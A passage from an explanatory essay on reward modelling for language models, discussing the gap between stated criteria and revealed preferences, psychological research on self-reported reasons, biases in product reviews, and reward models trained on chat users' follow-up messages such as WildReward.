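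| Whether a questioner accepts a coding answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Whether editors put a story on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

By field, at least 85% of preference was articulable in code, mathematics, law and journalism, compared with 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Some individual tasks had large gaps, including 26% for votes on mathematics answers and 28% for which code changes maintainers merge. The coding figure is provisional because that model had a different training recipe. The mechanics of comedy, such as misdirection followed by a reveal, predicted upvotes on jokes quite well, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to articulate.

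The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Experts' picks were the easiest to explain in words, and crowd votes were the hardest. This fits sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups hold some norms collectively and that these norms change too often to write down.

### Criteria that nobody found

A gap might only mean that the researchers overlooked some criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to search for criteria. One method shows a language model some texts with people's verdicts and asks it to propose criteria that would predict those verdicts. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

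To estimate what the search had missed, they used *capture–recapture*, a method for estimating how many species remain undiscovered from how often new ones still turn up. If nearly every new proposal repeats an old one, there is probably little left to find. Let $G$ be the improvement in AUC from the last round of searching, and $\mu$ the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. The estimated limit on the value of the undiscovered criteria is

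$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Suppose the last round added 0.01 and a fifth of its proposals were new. The limit is then 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025, the total that further rounds would add if each added a fifth as much as the one before. The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but important criterion found late could push the gains above the limit. Spangher and colleagues tested this by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 different points, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time.

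For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. More criteria of the same sort would clearly not reach 0.792. The result is less certain for other tasks. Ten have an estimate of this kind, and in five of them undiscovered criteria could add more than 0.05 to the AUC. For the papers that a conference selects for special presentation, they could add up to 0.086, which is more than the whole gap of 0.050.

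The full model could also be using clues unrelated to quality, such as a text's topic or posting time. In their strictest test, Spangher and colleagues removed the part of the full model's scores that correlated with such clues. The full model then stayed above the worded criteria in only three of 13 tasks, and one of those margins was within the noise. Its AUC fell to 0.737 for story upvotes and 0.773 for citations. If the criteria lost nothing under the same correction, their share would rise from 57% to 70% for stories and from 58% to 82% for citations. For acceptance at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the full model fell below the criteria, but Spangher and colleagues do not treat that gap as established.

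They consider this test too severe because a longer story may also be a better one, so removing the effect of length removes some real quality. The objection is fair, and it means the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. People seem to share some preferences about stories that even a long list of criteria misses.

### What selecting by stated criteria loses

Sixteen of the tasks use groups of texts, such as the answers to one question, in which people favored some texts over others. In 13 of them, the full model's top choice matched people's choice more often than the criteria model's did. The largest difference was 17 percentage points, for citations. When the two models picked different papers, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model.

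Spangher and colleagues then used language models to generate 18 responses to each prompt and added some written by people. The response the full model ranked highest fell at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, but the response the criteria model ranked highest reached only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. They conclude that emphasizing stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while the reverse does less harm to the stated criteria.

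Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model chose a first-person account with none.

This experiment is weaker than the one on human texts, because nobody asked people which generated stories they preferred. Selecting by stated criteria also still gained a little by the full model's standard, since the 60th percentile is above the median. Over-optimizing a policy for the criteria could turn that gain into a loss, but Spangher and colleagues left such a training run to future work.

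### Does a choice record them?

The full model's success shows that people's judgments contain evidence of their unstated preferences. But these judgments were mostly verdicts on single texts or totals of many votes, and paid labellers comparing two answers may behave differently. Spangher and colleagues advise against returning to paid comparisons. They consider the setting artificial and suspect that people who know they are being observed fall back on preferences they can state. Their results therefore support keeping verdicts and votes more than keeping pairwise preferences. A model also needs a great many choices to learn something subtle, because each one carries so little information.

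Choices also reflect influences that nobody would defend. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all of them denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

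Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers were not so wrong about why they chose. People tend to inspect goods from left to right, and a shopper who keeps preferring the latest pair unless it seems worse will end up with the last one. That shopper is judging quality, and position matters only because it sets the order. Under either explanation, the choices a reward model learns from contain an effect of order that has nothing to do with the stockings. Developers can cancel this effect by varying the order of the answers, but only because they know about it. A model that learns from choices picks up unstated preferences whether they reflect good taste or bias.

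### Judging one item or two

People's preferences can also reverse depending on whether they see options separately or together. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students about two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary valued the smaller, intact one more highly, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. As Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains, most people don't know how many entries a good dictionary has, so the number means little on its own, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

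In a later experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware thought more highly of 24 intact pieces than of a larger set that added seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference again reversed when people saw both sets together. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies with such reversals, so the effect does not depend on one example.

Comparisons make omissions easier to notice, which is a good reason to keep them. Most critics comment on one item at a time, and they will probably notice a typo in a medical answer more readily than a missing warning. If they saw a second answer that included the warning, the omission would be obvious. But this advantage comes from seeing two answers, so a critic who was shown both would have it too. Experience should also help critics judge a single item. A lexicographer knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for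 a dictionary, and an experienced referee knows what a thorough experiment looks like.

Chatbot users normally see only one answer, so separate judgments may predict their satisfaction better than joint judgments do, even if joint judgments are better at revealing what an answer lacks.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a similar problem with ratings of language model answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, they had people rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and the choices agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

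Ties caused much of the disagreement, so it is less serious than it sounds. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Both methods produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those. Some of these reversals are probably ordinary disagreement between people, since an annotator's choice matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one of the two verdicts was a tie.

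Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. These models are obsolete, but the result suggests that testing training on critiques only by asking people to compare two answers may favor training on comparisons.

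### Does a critique record what its writer really values?

Critics can also be wrong about their own reasons. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

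A third experiment is closer to criticism. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The cold group's low opinion of the teacher had lowered their view of these features, but they said that the features had lowered their opinion of him.

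Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their reactions often give a plausible cause rather than observe the real one. They also acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks add that in later research people predicted their own responses better than observers could, which suggests that people have some insight into themselves. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article mixed, because psychologists cite it constantly but no research program has continued its experiments.

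These experiments are about how people explain their own reactions, whereas a critique is mainly about the work. An editor's correction such as "It opened in 1889, not 1899" is right whatever made the editor dislike the paragraph. Complaints can be misleading, though, about how much each fault matters. A referee who dislikes a paper's conclusion may sincerely complain about its prose, and a reward model trained on many such reports would give prose too much weight.

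Giving reasons can even change the preference. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts'. The correlation was 0.55 for students who wrote about an unrelated decision instead. In a second study, analyzing their reasons also moved students' choices of college courses away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on criteria that aren't the best and then choose by them.

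The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, raises several doubts about the jam study. The students' reasons closely matched their own ratings, so they still knew what they liked. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, and may have forgotten the details. In a preliminary version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but the sample is too small to prove much. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself, since the new attitude might be better informed.

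For reward models, the main concern is that annotators who both choose an answer and explain the choice may choose differently if they write the explanation first. Having them record the choice first avoids this without adding work.

### Pointing at a passage

Critics don't need a general rule to say something useful. Someone who writes "this line spoils the ending" may be unable to say what makes an ending good, but has still pointed to an example of a problem. A model could learn from thousands of such remarks as it does from thousands of unexplained choices between texts, and each remark also identifies the relevant part of the text. An edit without a comment can do the same. So a critique can convey more than its writer could state as a rule, if the model learns from the remarks together with the texts. Most of this advantage disappears if a developer condenses the remarks into a list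 of criteria.

This reply addresses much of the articulability gap, but not all of it. Two annotators examined 50 texts per task that the full model scored highly and the criteria model did not. In 62% of the texts, they found qualities within the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. A critic can point to a twist. In 22%, they found qualities that depend on comparison with other texts, usually novelty. No single passage contains a story's novelty, but a well-read critic can still say that the idea is new.

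The annotators could recognize and name these qualities but often struggled to describe them beyond that. Turning the qualities they noticed into criteria for the LLM judge closed no more than 0.025 of the gap in AUC. Part of the difficulty must therefore be deciding whether a word such as "novel" applies to a particular story. When a critic calls a story novel, the remark supplies that human judgment, which the criterion alone lacks.

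However, people can be wrong about which passage affected them, so a critic's remark about a line does not prove that the line made the difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read that description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but leaving it out changed the average rating by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose the passage they asked about, and critics who choose their own passages may do better.

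Language models proposed the criteria that Spangher and colleagues used or adapted them from existing guidance, and none came from critics' comments on the texts. The results therefore estimate how much general criteria could convey when an LLM judge applies them. Real critiques could convey less, because critics mention only a few things, or more, because critics judge the particular case. Many critiques also include a verdict, such as a star rating or a recommendation to reject. A developer who keeps both the text and the verdict can learn from preferences that the critic never explained, without paying anyone for a separate comparison.

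## Product reviews and the bias of self-selected critics

A star rating and written review together can show much of what a reviewer thought of a product, but a reward model should reflect everyone who used the product, including the many customers who never write a review. Economists have spent about twenty years measuring how reviewers differ from other customers, so product reviews offer unusually good evidence on how self-selected critics can mislead.

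### Four sources of bias

Suppose a shop sells a new kettle. Its buyers have seen the picture and price and expect to like it. Some write reviews, perhaps because the kettle leaks or because they love it, while owners who find it ordinary don't bother. A reviewer whose kettle leaks may complain about the leak and never mention the comfortable handle. Later reviewers see an average of 4.8 stars and may hesitate to give it two.

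Paying people to compare items removes some of these biases.

| Source of bias | Product reviews | Paid comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys or reads | People pick products they expect to like | Developers assign the items, but annotators may not resemble users |
| Who speaks | Only customers who care enough to write | Annotators judge whatever they receive |
| What they mention | Whatever is easiest to notice or describe | A choice mentions nothing, but noticeable features can still decide it |
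| Earlier comments | Reviewers usually see the average so far | Annotators can work separately, though they share instructions |

The first row is only a partial gain, because paid annotators such as OpenAI's 40 contractors are a selected group too.

### How silence can reverse a ranking

Suppose products A and B have 1,000 users each. A satisfies 90% of its users and B satisfies 80%. Unhappy users comment 20% of the time and happy users 2%. The last row of the table changes only the comment rate for B's unhappy users, to 5%.

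| Product | Unhappy users | Negative comments | Happy users | Positive comments | Negative share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 900 | 18 | 53% |
| B | 200 | 40 | 800 | 16 | 71% |
| B, with quieter unhappy users | 200 | 10 | 800 | 16 | 38% |

In the first two rows, the comments make both products look terrible, but A still looks better than B. In the last row, B looks better than A, although B's users are just as unhappy as before.

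A short formula shows when the order survives. Let $q$ be the share of users who are unhappy, and let $p_u$ and $p_h$ be the chances that an unhappy and a happy user comment. Then, on average,

$$\frac{\text{negative comments}}{\text{positive comments}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p_u}{p_h}$$

At first $p_u/p_h$ is 10 for both products, so it inflates their ratios of unhappy to happy comments equally. This adds the same constant to each product's Bradley–Terry score, which is logarithmic, so their order doesn't change. The order can reverse when $p_u/p_h$ differs enough between products. B's true ratio of unhappy to happy users is 2.25 times A's, so B ranks above A once its unhappy users comment less than 8.9% of the time. That could easily happen if B is cheap and people throw it away rather than complain.

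The standard correction is to divide each count by the chance of commenting. For A, 20 negative comments divided by 0.2 gives 100 unhappy users, and 18 positive comments divided by 0.02 gives 900 happy ones, which are the true numbers. The correction is noisy when few people comment. Each positive comment stands for 50 users, so if 14 or 22 happy users had commented instead of 18, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would shift by 200 users in either direction.

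A bigger problem is that the developer has to know how likely users are to comment. A developer who assumes that B's quieter users also comment 20% of the time will estimate 50 unhappy users from 10 negative comments, instead of 200. B then appears to disappoint 6% of its users, compared with 10% for A, so the "corrected" figures still put A and B in the wrong order.

The developer can't detect the mistake just by knowing how many users stayed silent. If B had 50 unhappy users who commented 20% of the time and 950 happy users who commented 1.7% of the time, it would also get about 10 negative and 16 positive comments. The two comment counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the number of unhappy users and the comment rate of each group. Surveying a random sample of silent users would supply the missing information, but the developer would then be paying for feedback again.

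A related correction accounts for which items get feedback. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, describe dividing a user's feedback on an output by the probability that the old system produced it. A company can record this probability, but not a customer's chance of commenting. However, commercial systems normally show only their most likely output, so the alternatives have no chance of receiving a comment, and no weighting can recover opinions about them.

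### Who buys and who speaks

Online ratings typically have a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analyzed 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of companies from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 72% were five-star reviews, 15% were one-star, and less than 6% were two-star or three-star.

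When researchers asked everyone in an experiment to rate the same music CD, most ratings fell in the middle, and only 3% of people gave it five stars and 7% one star. Amazon's ratings of that CD were J-shaped and had a higher average, so tastes alone don't explain the J shape. People who expect to dislike a CD don't buy it, which likely raises the average, and buyers with moderate opinions often don't post a rating, which likely reduces the number of middling ones. The experiment removed both effects at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

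The J shape is not universal either. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, found no such shape in 15 million ratings from two websites for beer enthusiasts. People who rate beers as a hobby presumably rate the mediocre ones too.

The effect of who buys is easiest to see when the buyers change over time. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books from publication. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. Across the whole sample, the average after $t$ weeks was roughly

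$$3.89 + 0.42\,e^{-0.156t}$$

New books started about 0.42 stars above their long-run level, and the excess halved every four and a half weeks. Li and Hitt suggest this happened because an author's fans buy first. Ratings were more likely to fall when the author had already published many books, which supports this explanation. Leaving out the first five reviews of each book, which the author's friends could have inflated, barely changed the result.

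Later buyers didn't fully allow for the fans' enthusiasm. Sales rose by about 12% when a book's rating was temporarily 0.23 stars too high. Among the books with falling ratings, 27% dropped below their long-run average for a while before recovering. Li and Hitt attribute this dip to disappointed buyers misled by the early reviews. A developer who compares reviews of a month-old product with reviews of a year-old one would partly be comparing fans with ordinary customers.

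The clearest evidence on who writes reviews comes from an Airbnb experiment reported in *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021). It covered guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and had not written one after eight or nine days. Airbnb randomly chose listings whose guests would be offered a $25 coupon for a review, and sent the other guests only a reminder. The coupon raised the review rate by 53%, to 37% of stays, and the additional reviews had lower ratings and slightly more negative text. Guests who reviewed only because of the coupon were therefore less satisfied than those who would have written anyway. Even with the coupon, 63% of stays got no review, so the experiment doesn't show what most silent guests thought.

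Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, treated missing ratings as evidence of how satisfied traders were. They studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other. They sorted the auctions into 25 patterns by who left a rating, what kind of rating it was and who went first. They then estimated which satisfaction rates and rating habits would best reproduce how often each pattern occurred. Although 99% of buyers' ratings were positive, they estimated that only 79% of buyers were satisfied and about 20% were mildly dissatisfied. The mildly dissatisfied buyers often left no rating, partly because sellers could retaliate with a bad one.

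This method needs two parties who rate each other, and it assumes that people who comment do so honestly. Ordinary product reviews come from one side only, so researchers must find another way to model the decision to write a review. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimates that customers of the film rental company Blockbuster posted a review 6% of the time if they were unsatisfied, 23% if indifferent and 32% if satisfied.

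Satisfied eBay and Blockbuster customers were more likely to comment than unsatisfied ones, whereas in the example of A and B, unhappy users commented more. At Blockbuster's commenting rates, only 2% of A's comments and 4% of B's would be negative. But in conversations with chatbots, complaints can outnumber praise by 17 to 1. A developer therefore can't use commenting rates estimated on one site to correct the comments on another.

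### What reviewers choose to mention

Dellarocas and Wood also read the text that accompanied the eBay ratings. Most of the praise was generic, like "Great transaction - A+++", while complaints usually identified a problem. Of the buyers' negative comments, 40% concerned items that never arrived, 35% the quality of the item, and 16% slow shipping or poor communication. Of their neutral comments, 50% concerned quality.

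A model trained on these comments would learn much more about what ruins a purchase than about what makes one excellent. Short auction notes are an extreme case, and a long book review may well explain what the reader enjoyed. But the imbalance matters for policies that need to do more than avoid obvious faults.

Written comments have an advantage over star ratings here, because about two-thirds of the negative comments were not about the coin's quality. A model trained only on ratings would count a parcel that never arrived against the coin, whereas a developer with the text could exclude those comments.

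### How earlier reviews sway later ones

To measure *herding*, the tendency to follow earlier opinions, researchers have to separate it from quality, since a good product will receive high ratings both early and late. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this with a randomized experiment on a social news website, giving some comments an artificially high starting score and others an artificially low one. A high start made later positive votes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. After a low start, some people followed the negative vote and others corrected it, and the two reactions canceled out. In a separate account, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) adds that the treatment did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least some people must have changed their opinions.

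That experiment used comments, whereas Lederrey and West studied products, although they relied on chance instead of randomization. They looked for beers whose first rating was in the top 15% of first ratings on one website and in the bottom 15% on the other. The beer was the same on both sites, so its quality could not explain a difference in later ratings. The second rating was half a standard deviation higher on the site with the favorable start, and a difference was still noticeable after 20 ratings. This design is convincing if chance determined which site had the favorable start. Differences between the sites' users could bias the comparison, since 74% are American on one site and 38% on the other, but Lederrey and West balanced the sample so that each site had the high start equally often.

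Some earlier theories predicted that herding would wash out as ratings accumulated. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that it need not. In their model, a person whose private opinion is $r$ sees the current average $x$ and posts the rating

$$R = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)r$$

where $\lambda$ measures how easily the person is swayed. If $\lambda$ is unrelated to $r$, the average eventually reaches the true mean $\mu$. Otherwise, it settles at

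$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\text{Cov}(\lambda, r)}{1-E[\lambda]}$$

where the covariance in the numerator is positive if people with high opinions are easier to sway, and negative if people with low opinions are.

For example, suppose half the customers privately rate a product 1 out of 1 and ignore the average, while the other half privately rate it 0.5 and move halfway toward the average. The true mean is 0.75, but the posted average settles at 0.83. A rival product with a true mean of 0.80, whose customers all ignore the average, would rank lower even though people like it more. Kontalexi and colleagues also show that when $\lambda$ depends on how far the average is from a person's own opinion, a few early ratings can determine where the average ends up. These results are theoretical, and it is uncertain how closely real customers resemble the model.

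A developer could reduce herding by using only the earliest reviews, whose writers had little to copy. However, early reviewers of books are disproportionately fans, so they are a worse sample of readers. Using paid annotators who work alone is a better way to avoid herding, as long as they can't see other clues to what people think, such as an author's reputation, which can also sway professional referees.

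### Fake and AI-written reviews

Some reviews don't come from customers. Trustpilot reports flagging about 6% of submitted reviews as fake, most of them through automated detection. This figure excludes any fakes it missed. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably recognize AI-written reviews from their text, so Lerman and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of them.

One study of Trustpilot reviews compared those from the week before and the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. If businesses use AI to write fake reviews, these events should mainly affect unverified reviews, which Trustpilot has not linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. Unverified ratings were already about one star lower than verified ratings of the same company. After the events, the gap widened by 0.017 stars, and the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose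 by 0.34 percentage points. New models accounted for most of the change, and price cuts had little effect.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that some businesses use AI to attack their competitors. They acknowledge that businesses may also write fake praise and that Trustpilot may be better at removing it. The shift is statistically clear but very small. The estimate covers only how much activity changed within a week of each event, so it can't be used to tell how many reviews AI writes overall. The data end in 2024, and models have become much more capable since.

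Developers can guard against fakes by using only verified reviews, but this may introduce another bias. Lerman and colleagues note that businesses may encourage satisfied customers in particular to leave verified reviews. This, rather than fakes, could explain part of the one-star gap between verified and unverified reviews.

### Training on ratings and reviews

Recommender systems use ratings to predict how much a particular customer will like a particular product. Some also use review text to explain the ratings, for example by linking words about a beer's smell to a hidden factor that separates customers who like strong aromas from those who don't. So review text can carry usable information about preferences. But unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing products, a reward model has to score new answers that a policy writes.

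In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of ratings as a reward for generated text. They trained a translation model on 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to English-to-Spanish machine translations of 69,412 product titles. They measured the model's quality with BLEU, a score for how closely translations match reference translations.

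| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Shuffled star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Reproducing translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Reproducing a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Reproducing all the rated translations | 34.5 |

Real ratings were no more useful as rewards than shuffled ones. The model improved when it learned to reproduce translations from eBay's existing system, but training only on those with five stars made no significant difference. The gain came from seeing product titles, which its earlier training lacked, rather than from the shoppers' opinions.

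Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the star ratings, and the result resembled over-optimization. The policy's estimated reward went up, but its BLEU score did not change significantly, and its translations needed more editing to match the references. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with serious errors.

The ratings were poor evidence of translation quality. Half of the titles had five stars, and the shoppers' ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with those of three bilingual experts. The experts also agreed little with each other, so some of this mismatch reflects the difficulty of the task. But shoppers had no instructions, and they may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience with eBay. A sentence of explanation would have helped to separate these, so reviews with text might be better evidence than stars alone.

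The conditions under which eBay's shoppers gave their stars seem a more likely cause of the failure than the star format itself. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence describe a later comparison in which people rated translations more consistently on a five-point scale than they chose between pairs. Agreement was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the pairs, where 1 is perfect, after the researchers removed inconsistent raters from the five-point group and disputed translations from the pairwise group. A few hundred five-point ratings were enough to train a reward model that significantly improved a translation system.

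Shoppers' searches worked better than their star ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, then rewarded the model for using the search words. The share of search words in its translations rose to 68%, from 63% when it had only learned to reproduce existing translations. BLEU barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.5. The search words are a by-product of shoppers' real need to find something, although they aren't criticism.

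No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reward model to learn what makes a product good from reviewers' explanations, then used that model to improve a policy. The nearest examples treat reviews as text to generate, not as judgments of the product. *IDRF* (2026) trains a text generator on Amazon fashion reviews and then rewards it for writing text that a star-rating classifier classifies as a one-star review. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model for film reviews on 10,000 simulated choices, generated by adding random noise to a sentiment classifier's scores.

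Part of the reason may be that most reviews judge things a language model can't produce. A complaint about a leaking kettle is little help in scoring a chatbot's answer. Reviews of recipes, textbooks or software manuals would be more suitable because a language model can write all three. A developer could use these reviews to test whether their text provides a better reward signal than their star ratings.

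## Learning scores from chat users' complaints

Chatbot users' complaints, unlike product reviews, are about the kind of text that a policy writes. If a user responds to an answer about the Eiffel Tower with "It opened in 1889, not 1899", a developer can turn that reply into a label for the answer. But most replies don't judge the previous answer, and those that do show what the user wanted, which is not always what a chatbot should provide.

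### Finding feedback in conversations

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After removing conversations that were offensive or not in English, they had 223 left. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback, which they sorted into five categories.

| Category | Example | Number |
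|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant the tower in Paris" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the year?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, it opened in 1889" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Rephrasing a question counts as a complaint because people rarely repeat a question that a chatbot has answered well. A request for clarification is weaker evidence of a bad answer, since the answer may have been right but incomplete.

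To find feedback automatically, they gave these definitions to Mixtral, an open-weight language model, and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its category. Mixtral found 58 of the 101 pieces, along with 76 passages that didn't match the manual annotation. When the instructions left out the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched.

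From the whole collection, the method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this imbalance unsurprising, because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

They then trained language models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, preferred the largest trained model to its untrained version 78% of the time. When the model was trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers instead, the figure was 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on chat answers, whether or not users had praised them. Similarly, eBay's translation model learned from product titles rather than from shoppers' star ratings.

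### From five levels of satisfaction to a score

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used users' follow-up messages to train a reward model. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral ones were new requests.

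Their method has five steps.

1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the user's request, the answer and the user's next message, and assigns one of five levels of satisfaction. Its instructions call for strong evidence before it chooses anything but neutral.
2. A program looks for implicit praise. If a neutral message is close in meaning to one that expressed praise no more than two turns away, the program relabels it as positive. This added 12,310 positive labels. In a check of 20 such cases, the researchers agreed with 90%.
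3. The language model re-examines complaints about refusals. If the request was harmful and the chatbot rightly declined it, the complaint no longer counts against the answer. This corrected 572 labels.
4. The researchers discard the remaining neutral messages, which leaves 186,000 labeled answers.
5. They train the reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the answer.

The table shows how the levels might apply to replies about the Eiffel Tower.

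| Level | Example | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "It opened in 1889, not 1899" | 2 |
| Neutral | "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting! What else did they build for the fair?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thanks" | 4 |

Some of these labels come from the language model rather than from users. If a message is unclear, the instructions allow the model to judge the answer itself, marking a very good one as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues report that the recovered praise enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positive labels, or nearly 30% of the dataset. In the first sample, only one in 18 messages that expressed an opinion was positive. Much of the difference presumably comes from the wider definition of praise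 and the model's own judgments.

The reward model also isn't given the text of the complaint. WildReward converts "It opened in 1889, not 1899" to a score of 2, and the reward model has to infer what was wrong from the answer alone. WildReward therefore tests the value of users' unprompted judgments of single answers, and provides little evidence about the value of the words in a critique.

The training method, *ordinal regression*, uses the order of the four labels. For each answer $x$, the reward model estimates three probabilities, namely that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The penalty is

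$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{I}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The score is then

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x)$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7, which falls between a correction and positive engagement. The penalty is 0.84 if the user's reply is positive engagement, 1.24 if it is a correction and 3.44 if it is a rejection, so training adjusts the reward model more strongly when its prediction is further from the actual reply.

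A score of 2.7 is the average label the reward model predicts, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it has a meaning on its own. A developer could reject every answer that scores below 2, whatever the prompt. However, averaging the labels treats the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from engagement to thanks, and the data don't establish this.

Peng and colleagues tested this property on 948 answers held out from training. WildReward was much better than preference-trained reward models at scoring answers that users liked above answers that other users disliked. But the test favors WildReward because the same method produced the test labels and WildReward's training labels. The researchers also removed complaints that they attributed to personal preference rather than to a bad answer.

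### Comparing WildReward with preference-trained models

The results are mixed on standard benchmarks, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. RM-Bench Hard tests whether the model picks the right answer despite misleading length or style. RewardBench covers a broader range of tasks, and PPE Human tests agreement with people's choices. The table shows the percent accuracy of four of the ten reward models Peng and colleagues compared.

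| Reward model | Base model | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench | PPE Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | Qwen3 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 62.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward, 20B | InternLM2 | 62.8 | 90.2 | 61.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Llama 3 | 55.8 | 90.4 | 60.6 |
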